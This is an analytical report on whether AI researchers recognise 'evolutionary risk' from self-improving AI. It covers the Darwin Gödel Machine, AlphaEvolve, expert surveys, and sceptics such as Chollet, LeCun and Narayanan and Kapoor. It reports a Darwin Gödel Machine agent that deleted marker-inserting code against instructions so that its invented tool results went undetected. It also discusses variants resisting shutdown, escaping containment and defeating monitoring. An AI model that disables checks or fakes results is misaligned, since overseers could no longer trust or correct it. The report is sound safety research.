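Public critics reject the premise of an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues cite the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued years earlier that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns would keep self-improving systems from rapidly outgrowing human understanding and control. His argument is about the speed of improvement and leaves open whether systems that improve more slowly could come under selection, so such dissent should not count as a rejection of evolutionary risk.

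Surveys from after the summer of 2026 have not settled the matter either. The headline of Sandle's November article says researchers are alarmed about self-improving systems, but the majority reported in the article favours slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers could want that because they worry about self-improvement, cyberattacks, job losses or the concentration of power.

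## How much does the research literature discuss evolutionary risk?

Published research discusses evolutionary risk, but a few people wrote most of the detailed accounts, and engineers who build evolving systems tend to describe the dangers in other terms. This conclusion is based on selected papers rather than a systematic count, so it cannot show what share of the literature covers the subject. The papers come from safety research and work on systems that evolve or modify themselves, where the subject is most likely to appear.

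### Selection in the safety literature

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered futures in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent beings but gradually eliminates everything people care about. He argued that in some circumstances only worldwide coordination could prevent this.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, explains selection as a mechanism in its own right. The explanation takes up about three of the paper's roughly forty pages, in a chapter on competition between AI developers. One example is recommendation algorithms, which are already in use. Platforms refine the algorithms that hook users and drop those that hold attention less well. Platforms that refuse to compete in this way lose influence, so the most addictive algorithms spread.

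The three argue that people have only "nominal influence" over which AI systems spread, and cite the history of OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-making structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which later decided that it had to sell products too. This history shows that competition changes companies, but it doesn't show which traits competition favours in AI systems. A company under commercial pressure may still reject a model that misbehaves, because its customers would reject it too.

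They also expect companies to put some AI systems in charge of developing others. People would then lose part of their control over selection, and a breeder scenario would start to become an ecosystem scenario.

The chapter recommends safety regulation, records of training data, human oversight of important decisions, AI for cyberdefence, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. These recommendations are less distinctive than its argument, since someone worried only about a reckless commercial race could support all six. Several would ease the pressure to compete, but none specifically limits copying or requires developers to record which system descends from which.

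According to a footnote, the overview is for a wide audience, whereas most of its authors' work is for empirical AI researchers. The overview is therefore weak evidence of what those researchers have read. Hendrycks also wrote the other long treatment from 2023, which Müller and colleagues rely on. Someone who only counted publications could mistake this small, connected group for a broad literature.

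Other safety research, such as Lermen's paper and the "misevolution" experiments, comes close to the subject without relying on selection.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Engineers who build evolving systems know that selection operates in them, because they designed it, but they recognise the risk only if they also consider selection a hazard. The best-known recent example of such a system is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built to improve coding agents.

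The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. It works as follows:

1. The researchers start an archive with one agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The model's weights never change.
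2. The program picks a parent from the archive.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on a coding benchmark.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the program discards it.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. A simplified version of this rule divides each agent's score by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets 50 ÷ 5 = 10. A childless agent that solves 20% gets 20 ÷ 1 = 20, so the weaker agent is twice as likely to be the next parent.

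In nature, no rule holds a variant back for having already bred successfully. Zhang and colleagues chose their rule so that the program would explore many lines of descent, including those that start badly. In the line that led to the best agent on one benchmark, two agents scored lower than their parents. Agents that enter the archive stay there, so a successful variant cannot drive the others extinct.

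After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers also tested one version in which the agent that wrote the changes never improved, and another with no archive, in which each agent built on the latest one. Both did worse.

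The Polyglot result also shows a weakness of selection by testing. During the run, the program tested agents on at most 50 Polyglot tasks. The best agent solved 38% of them, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. With so few tasks, luck typically moves a score by six or seven points, so the agent with the highest of many scores tends to be lucky as well as good.

The improvements also carried over to a newer model. The agents had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and when the researchers replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent using the new model. The inherited traits were useful in this case, but a company that replaced a model but kept the surrounding code could also preserve harmful ones.

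### The hazards its designers reported

Zhang and colleagues discuss safety at some length. They warn that if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, self-improvement "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". Although they don't call this an evolutionary risk, it is one, because it involves inherited changes and a test that favours some of them. They also warn that changes might introduce security weaknesses or make the code too complicated for people to understand.

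Their safety discussion does not mention variants that resist shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere, the dangers that most concern Müller and colleagues, but their precautions would help against both. The researchers ran every agent in an isolated environment, with time limits and little network access. They allowed changes only to the agent's own code, monitored the results, kept a full record of each agent's ancestry and did not put the agents to practical use. They describe this as human oversight, but no person approved each change before the program tested it and added the new agent to the archive.

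In a separate experiment, one agent cheated when researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false reports of tool use. The language model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when it had only made up the results. The researchers' software inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool's output, and the agent lost points.

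One agent earned the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so it could keep inventing results without the checker detecting it. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. If parents were chosen roughly in proportion to score and both agents had the same number of children, the cheating agent would be chosen about 1.2 times as often (2.0 ÷ 1.67), and its children would inherit the disabled check.

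The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that cheating was more frequent when they didn't hide it. They caught this case by looking at what the agent had changed. A single case doesn't show how often selection favours cheating, but it does show that the researchers saw selection reward the wrong trait and published the result. They also say that "scaled up versions" of their work could be unsafe.

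### How firmly people control the breeding

The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the breeder scenario, because the agents could not change the benchmarks or the rule for picking parents. They did control the supply of variants, since each agent decided what to change in its own code.

That division may not last, because Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future agents edit the process that picks parents and maintains the archive. The reason they give for keeping this part of selection under human control is their limited computing budget, not safety. They also suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest. The two suggestions are compatible only if the unmodifiable part has final control over which agents survive.

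According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This gives people less control over how variants arise, but they can still control selection if they choose the tests and decide which variants to keep. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants). Its designers are therefore breeding for the quality of a lineage.

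AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, leaves people with more control. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop that "mimics natural selection": a language model modifies the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to a method of computing on encrypted data. A programmer supplied the instructions, some starting code and the evaluator, and only correct, high-scoring programs went back into the database.

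These descriptions present selection as an engineering technique. That is reasonable, because AlphaEvolve evolves solutions to problems, such as a program that searches for a mathematical object, and not the system that produces those solutions. A better solution is no better at altering AlphaEvolve. A paper on this kind of evolution can leave out runaway AI without its authors having overlooked anything, so such papers are weak evidence about the neglect claim.

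AlphaEvolve offers some evidence of how hard it is to specify what one wants from evolution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions, even though they could tell when a mathematical answer was invalid. Breeders of general-purpose agents would have to specify honesty or obedience, which are much harder to check.

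### Agents that keep what they learn

A harness is the software around a language model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. *Continual Harness* (Karten) describes an agent whose harness changes while it works. A separate model call rereads the record of what the agent has done, then updates the agent's main prompt, memories, saved skills and subagents (helper agents for particular jobs) without restarting the run. Across 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, 62% of the agent's actions came from skills it had saved.

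Karten says the next step is to audit evidence more strictly, so that the agent improves itself more reliably. This would also help with safety, since an agent that saves a mistaken lesson may act on it for the rest of the run. But this safety concern is about errors in one agent, not selection.

*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses Continual Harness with several controls. The system records the trigger and purpose of each edit and keeps earlier versions that users can restore. The agent can add to its base prompt but cannot rewrite it. These features give developers a record of descent, whether or not they added them with evolution in mind.

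The same system can also pass on what an agent learns in two ways. Users can ask to keep some entries available in later sessions, and developers can train later models on the record of the agent's work. A developer could delete a bad entry from the harness and still train the next model on work that the entry had influenced. Detecting this would require a record of which work went into training, as well as the history of edits to the harness.

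### Warnings from people who evolve machines

Some of the earliest detailed warnings came from researchers who use evolution as a tool. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman on the safety of open-ended AI, which keeps producing novelty without a fixed end point. The field is small, and some of the researchers who give the warnings also build the systems. Clune is a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, and he and Lehman helped collect the accounts of digital organisms that evolved ways around what their breeders intended.

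*Robot Evolution*, published five years before the PNAS article, gives a fuller account of the dangers. Its lead author, Ágoston Eiben, co-wrote a textbook on evolutionary computing, and he wrote the paper with an ecologist and two philosophers. They distinguish three risks. Robots might multiply until they use up space, energy or raw materials. They might evolve harmful ways of doing their assigned tasks, such as dismantling houses for the stone. Or they might come to dominate people by being more capable, perhaps kindly, as a parent restricts a child.

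To keep people in control, Eiben and his co-authors mainly propose letting robots reproduce only in a central facility, where people could limit their numbers, test each new robot and halt reproduction with a kill switch. They also suggest running simulations to predict where evolution is heading, and giving robots values such as having no wish to reproduce independently. Since each robot's design exists as a digital file, people could inspect and destroy the file before anyone built the robot.

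Eiben and his co-authors don't trust any of these measures to work permanently, because evolving robots might change in ways that defeat the measures. The robots might stop sharing the data that people use to monitor them. Built-in values might disappear over generations, so people would have to check every new robot for them. Robots with big eyes or appealing gestures might leave more descendants, because people would become fond of them and hesitate to use the kill switch. They conclude that people would have to keep adjusting their controls, as in an arms race. Their conclusion is close to the PNAS paper's claim that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it.

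A central facility suits robots better than software. No 3D printer in 2021 could make a complete robot with its own processor, battery and sensors, so a robot that escaped would have struggled to reproduce, whereas a program needs only a computer that will run it to reproduce. The nearest equivalent for software would be control over who can start new copies on cloud servers.

*Robot Evolution* shows that a leading specialist had recognised the risk by 2021, which counts against the neglect claim. But he and his co-authors also wrote that robot evolution raised issues "outside the current discourse on AI and robot ethics", and that awareness had to come before the technology matured. They evidently thought most of their colleagues had not yet considered the risk, which supports the claim.

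### Can a system become a lineage?

In a July 2026 letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh turned the warning into a proposal for regulators. Current rules on AI mostly concern a system's intended use, abilities, transparency, security and human oversight. Rana and Singh argue that such rules can miss when a single system becomes a population of variants that persist and compete. They would add an "evolvability risk assessment" based on five properties. The table applies these properties to the three systems.

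| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances | One new agent per round | New candidate programs | Can change its subagents, but within one run |
| Changes persist | In the archive of agents | In the database of programs | In prompts, memories, skills and subagents |
| Source of variation | Agents edit their own code | A language model edits programs | A model call rewrites parts of the harness |
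| Selection pressure | Benchmark scores | The user's evaluator | No competing variants |
| Access to the outside world | Isolated, with little network access | Code runs in an evaluator | Games, in the reported test |

The Darwin Gödel Machine has the first four properties and is still among the more carefully contained systems. AlphaEvolve also has those four, although its programs are not agents. The five properties therefore identify evolution better than they identify danger, which depends much more on outside access and on what is evolving. Selection pressure rules out especially few systems, because Rana and Singh include market performance, which every commercial product faces.

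They propose more specific conditions for release. An agent should not be able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers should digitally sign each variant, run it in isolation, test whether it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions, and be able to revoke it. They should also keep independent logs of risky actions and lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and settings.

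These records would be useful even to people who doubt the evolutionary argument. If an agent caused harm, its developer could use them to find every other agent with the same fault, much as a food company uses batch numbers to recall a product. But records can't reveal a fault that nobody has noticed, and they cover only developers who keep them. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers, so a regulator would still have to decide how many unsupervised copies or how much persistent memory to allow.

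The letter provides little evidence of AI researchers' opinions, since both its authors work in medical research. If frontier labs adopted lineage records and named selection as the reason, that would be much better evidence that people in AI recognise the risk.

### What a systematic count would need

A systematic count would need a defined set of papers, such as everything on self-improving agents from the main machine-learning conferences over three years, and a random sample from that set. About 384 papers would be enough to estimate the share that discuss evolutionary risk to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence. If the topic were very rare, a smaller sample could still set a useful upper limit. For example, finding no mention in 300 papers would suggest that the true share was below about 1%.

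A keyword search would not be enough to measure how much the literature discusses evolutionary risk. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) cites papers such as "Harness Evolution as Learning" and "Learning from Research: Toward Lifelong Agent Harness Evolution", in which "evolution" seems to mean little more than improvement over time. "Selection" is just as ambiguous, since engineers select models, features and data. A search would also miss warnings that use different terms, such as the one about misalignment growing over generations.

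People would therefore have to read the papers and classify each by whether it explains how selection among AI systems could cause harm, mentions this in passing, or leaves it out, with a separate category for drift in a single agent. They should also record whether the paper describes a system in which selection could produce dangerous agents, because a paper on image recognition would have no reason to discuss the subject.

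At least two people should classify every paper independently, and they should correct their rate of agreement for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each find evolutionary risk in 5% of the papers. They would agree on 90.5% of papers by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²), mostly because both would usually find nothing. If they actually agreed on 95%, kappa would be only about 0.47, which is moderate agreement at best. For a rare topic, the readers would need clear definitions and practice on trial papers before their count was reliable.

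The count should cover authors as well as papers. A few people who publish often could make the concern look common, and a warning in a paper with thirty authors may reflect the views of only one or two of them. Asking a sample of those authors whether they had discussed the risk would help separate what a team thinks from what it chose to publish.

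## Are unworried researchers uninformed or unpersuaded?

Some unworried researchers have never studied the arguments for extreme AI risk, while others know them and disagree. Nobody has measured how large each group is, but in interviews from 2022, about four in ten machine-learning researchers did not accept the main arguments even after hearing them explained. No study set out to test how researchers respond to the evolutionary argument, so we can only infer how they would.

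### What experts knew and believed

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts on what they knew about AI safety as well as what they believed. Severin Field, who later led the interviews with 25 researchers, emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme. These fellows made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

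According to Field, 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers. These percentages fit a total of 86 people exactly but cannot come from 111, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so they appear to come from just seven people. Comparisons between professions are therefore very rough.

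Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that researchers raised in earlier interviews with Vael Gates.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Academics' average | Industry average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may deserve moral concern | 57% | 3.29 | 3.21 | 4.29 |
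| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
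| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The most popular statement, with 77% agreement (78% in the paper's abstract), was that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% thought such risks were overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, because a researcher can think a danger deserves attention and still find the public discussion of it exaggerated. The first statement also doesn't define "catastrophic".

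Field also asked how well respondents knew several ideas from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract inaccurately describes them as those who "had heard of" it, although the scale had a separate answer for people who had merely heard of a term. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. For the general problem of AI alignment, 47% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 23% said the same of scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people.

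Researchers may know of evolutionary risk without knowing it by that name, as some do with instrumental convergence. About half of respondents expected advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least 30% expected this without knowing instrumental convergence well.

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will lack goals of its own, that people can always turn it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to seek self-preservation and control, and they want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Field identified these worldviews by linking answers that had a correlation of at least 0.25. This shows which opinions tend to go together, but it doesn't show that experts fall into two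 camps, because the same correlations could appear if most experts were somewhere in between.

Field adds that people with the second worldview see future AI as more like a species than a tool. None of the nine statements mentions species, copying or selection, even though the comparison to a species sounds evolutionary. Neither worldview covers a tool that spreads without goals.

### Does knowledge cause concern?

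Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to −0.05. Field compared four safety concepts with five main beliefs, and chance alone would make about one of those 20 pairs look statistically significant.

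Opinions differed more about the off switch. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Safety researchers may explain part of this gap. Their average score on that statement was so low that none of the seven can have agreed with it. If all 111 respondents answered, the better-informed group contained about 26 people, of whom four agreed. If all seven safety researchers were in that group, excluding them would raise the share who agreed to four in 19, or 21%. The gap would shrink from 26 points to 20, which is too small to clearly rule out chance.

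Even a strong link between knowledge and concern would not show that learning about AI safety makes people worried, because worried people may seek out the literature. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers are worried before reading about AI safety. Half of them then read about it, as do a tenth of the other 70, and nobody changes their mind. A survey would find that 15 of the 22 readers (68%) were worried, compared with 15 of the 78 non-readers (19%).

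In Field's data, the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts than the others did. A sceptic could infer that people worry about AI because they do not understand how it works, but that inference would be as weak as the one about safety literature. Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement is plausible, but the correlations cannot establish it.

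### What happens when researchers hear the arguments

Field also ran an experiment that randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, so differences in prior interest could not explain the result. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading. One text was a warning by Stuart Russell, and another came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts rapid progress towards very powerful AI. A third, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, comes closest to the evolutionary argument because it warns about technologies that can copy themselves. The control was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI.

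Respondents' concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect. The experiment was too small to rule one out. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a common rule of thumb is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, was about 1.2 points for these statements. If the 87 people who got that far were divided evenly, about 22 read each text. With groups of that size, the study could reliably detect only differences in final scores of about one point or more, the gap between "neutral" and "agree". Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but would still probably miss a shift of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

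Judging by their comments, some respondents might still disagree after reading more. One thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another wrote that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. A reader objected to extrapolating from past trends, pointing out that the same reasoning would eventually predict impossibly small transistors. These people had considered at least some of the arguments and had reasons for rejecting them.

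Long conversations give a clearer picture of what researchers think once they understand an argument. In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all came from lists of people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. The interviews covered the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

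About 40% of the researchers who responded to each argument were unpersuaded after hearing it. For the argument about designers' intentions, 40 of 95 never called it valid, and for the argument about shutdown, 36 of 91 never did. Those who rejected the shutdown argument most often said that designers would not give a system objectives that created an incentive to avoid shutdown, or that people or other AI systems would monitor it.

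About four in ten interviewees had already heard of AI alignment. Around 64% of them accepted the argument about designers' intentions, compared with 53% of those new to alignment. Chance could easily produce this gap in such small groups. But over half of the newcomers accepted the argument when someone explained it, which suggests that many unworried researchers at the time were uninformed.

The count favours acceptance because it includes anyone who ever called the argument valid, and at least 18 people called it both valid and invalid during the conversation. Gates's invitations did not mention AI safety, but the response rate was very low, which biased the sample towards friendly people, who may be more inclined to agree with an interviewer.

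Five or six months later, 82 interviewees answered a follow-up email. Of these, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had taken new action at work because of it. They were not asked which way their beliefs had changed. Interviewees who had rejected the argument about designers' intentions reported a lasting effect more often than those who had accepted it, so the 42 cannot all be counted as people the interview persuaded.

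Gates and Collin Burns also showed introductory safety material to 28 machine-learning researchers, who preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. Some disliked philosophical approaches and asked for empirical evidence. The researchers rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each piece, not whether it changed their minds. One commenter noted that the favourite, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, spends little time explaining AI risk. If researchers have the same tastes in arguments about evolution, the example of the Avida programs that learned to recognise a test may persuade more of them than comparisons with lions and gorillas.

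Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found a clear change of opinion among members of the public at a Harvard talk. Soares gave the talk, which was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them.

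The study had no control group, and some participants may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Only eight of the 89 participants were faculty members or academic researchers, in any subject. The study shows that a talk can influence newcomers who choose to attend, but it doesn't estimate how AI researchers would respond.

A better study would take a random sample of conference authors and test their understanding of the evolutionary argument with a short quiz instead of asking how familiar they felt with it. Participants would then be randomly assigned to read either an explanation of the argument or an unrelated text of the same length. Another group could read the explanation together with a sceptic's reply, since a one-sided text may persuade people of a bad argument. All participants would then say which steps of the argument they accepted and how they ranked the danger, and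 would answer again after six months. Those who passed the quiz but rejected the argument would be the informed sceptics.

By the rule above, detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two groups would take about 576 people in each. At a response rate of 10%, that means inviting about 11,500 researchers. AI Impacts has sent its survey to more people than that, so this is feasible.

### Chollet on self-improvement

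The best-known sceptics are not uninformed. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet denies that a machine could keep increasing its intelligence by redesigning itself. He thinks intelligence depends on how well a mind fits its body and surroundings. He argues that people owe most of their abilities to language, books, tools and the work of others, and that no single person has designed a mind greater than their own. He expects a clever machine working alone to face the same limits.

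Chollet also points out that self-improving systems already exist. Science is one, because it produces instruments and knowledge that help scientists make further discoveries. Yet he argues that scientific progress has been roughly steady despite rapid growth in the number of scientists, because the remaining problems get harder and large groups are difficult to coordinate. He expects self-improving AI to meet similar obstacles.

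This is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion, but evolutionary risk does not depend on one. Chollet's view could even support the evolutionary argument, because if ability depends mainly on accumulated culture, a population of agents that inherits useful notes and tools could become more capable without any single agent being brilliant. His argument does offer some reassurance, since he also expects a growing system to provoke resistance from its surroundings. Defenders would respond to a spreading program, but they might not stop it.

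### LeCun on designed objectives

Field cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as considering the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe to be effectively zero. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador explained part of the reasoning in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article. They argue that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People have that desire because they descend from social animals for whom status improved the chances of survival and reproduction. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they will have such a drive only if someone builds it in.

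LeCun has also proposed a design that would let a system's builders keep control of its objectives. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and picks those with the lowest penalty. Its designers would set the basic penalties, and learning could not change them. The designers could include guardrails, such as a penalty for harming people.

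His argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone produces a will to power, but it counters concerns about evolutionary risk only if AI does not evolve. LeCun and Zador agree with Hendrycks that natural selection can produce a drive for dominance, so their reassurance would no longer apply if AI systems began to reproduce and compete without supervision. A prominent sceptic had therefore publicly accepted one of the main premises of evolutionary risk by 2019.

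Fixed objectives would help if every copy kept them, because selection cannot act on a trait that never varies. But even if a system's learning process cannot change its objectives, a person or another program with access to the code still could. Selection could also act on other parts, such as memory or tools, while the stated objectives stayed the same. Today's language-model agents do not have the design LeCun proposes, so we can infer little about them from its safety features.

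### Narayanan and Kapoor on normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broader case that AI is likely to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they reorganised their buildings and methods of work, which took a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay between a new AI ability and its widespread use, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous.

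Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A company can limit an agent's access, monitor what it does, require approval for important steps and shut down a process that goes wrong. None of these measures requires the agent to have good values. Like Boudry and Friederich, they doubt that competition must erode safety. Because they distrust predictions of particular catastrophes, they recommend resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage from many kinds of failure.

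Their argument answers more of the evolutionary case than the other sceptical arguments do, because it does not depend on how intelligent AI becomes. In a breeder scenario, limited access and careful monitoring would reduce unwanted copying. Resilience would still help if some systems escaped, because defenders would only need to remove copies faster than the systems made new ones.

The argument about slow adoption applies less well to programs that copy themselves onto poorly protected computers, because nobody has to adopt them. A hospital may need years to adopt a diagnostic system, but computer worms have spread around the world within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that security teams already deal with worms, but most worms do not produce new variants by themselves. Their case against an ecosystem scenario therefore depends on defenders keeping up with programs that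 change.

### Did sceptics change their minds in 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against the idea that ordinary precautions will reliably contain AI agents, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents involved. But the attack is compatible with each of the sceptics' positions. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could blame poor security and call for more layers of defence. A follower of LeCun could say that the agents lacked properly designed objectives. Chollet's argument concerns the pace of self-improvement, which the attack did not test.

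The surveys can't show whether informed sceptics became more worried, because none of them followed the same researchers through the year. The researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 would be good people to question again. Some of them rejected the argument about shutdown because they trusted human oversight, and they could say whether they still do.

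## What keeps the concern from reaching researchers or being voiced?

A concern about AI might not reach some researchers because AI's research communities work largely apart. Those who do hear of it might not voice it because, some researchers say, talking about extreme risks can damage an academic career. These are the best-supported explanations, but no study appears to have tested either for evolutionary risk, so applying them to it is an inference.

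The table grades the evidence for each proposed barrier. "Measured" means someone has done a count or survey, "reported by insiders" means people in the field describe the barrier from experience, and "conjectured" means it is plausible but untested.

| Proposed barrier | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate disciplines | Researchers rarely read or work with the people who make the argument | Measured between AI safety and AI ethics, conjectured for evolutionary biology |
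| Professional cost | Researchers keep quiet to protect their reputations or grants | Reported by insiders |
| Existential framing | Talk of extinction puts off people who might accept the mechanism | Conjectured |
| Misjudged colleagues | Worried researchers wrongly believe that they are alone | Measured for other opinions, conjectured for this one |
| Money and secrecy | Funders steer research elsewhere, and companies hold back results | Reported by insiders |

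### Separate disciplines

The evolutionary argument uses ideas such as Hamilton's rule and the Price equation, which an AI researcher may never need. Much of the recent debate has also taken place in PNAS and Quillette rather than at machine-learning conferences, so researchers who read only the papers in their own area could easily miss it.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They use "AI safety" to mean work on dangers such as deceptive systems and human extinction, and "AI ethics" to mean work on present harms such as biased decisions. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. About 94% of the papers concerned neither, even though three of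 the conferences specialise in these subjects.

They then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out authors with only one paper. Of these co-authorships, 83.1% were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If the same people had chosen co-authors at random, about half would have been within the same group, because the two groups are of similar size (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.5).

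The separation is real, but the headline figure seems to leave out the 2,328 authors, 51% of the network, who had used keywords from both lists. The percentages for safety researchers (73.5%), ethics researchers (68.2%) and both together (83.1%) fit one another exactly if Roytburg and Miller excluded all ties to these mixed authors. However, a single keyword from the other list was enough to make an author "mixed", so many of them may know little about the other field.

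In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had an AI model score about 3,500 AI safety and ethics papers, and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the tensions between the two fields. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper received the lowest engagement score simply for never mentioning the other field. A paper on protecting image classifiers from noisy data could therefore count as disengaged even if its authors had not refused to engage. They classed only 32 papers as attempts to discredit the other side, so most of the separation looks like inattention.

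Neither study includes evolutionary biologists or traces citations. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. That is reasonable for their purpose, but co-authorship is a poor test of whether someone has come across an argument, since researchers read the work of far more people than they write with. A better test would be to count how many of the people who cite Hendrycks's paper or the PNAS article publish at mainstream machine-learning conferences.

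In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) describe how the AI safety community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models and reads the forums' safety papers in her spare time. A community like this could discuss evolutionary risk for years without most AI researchers hearing of it. But Ahmed and colleagues also stress that its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so they carry its ideas outwards too.

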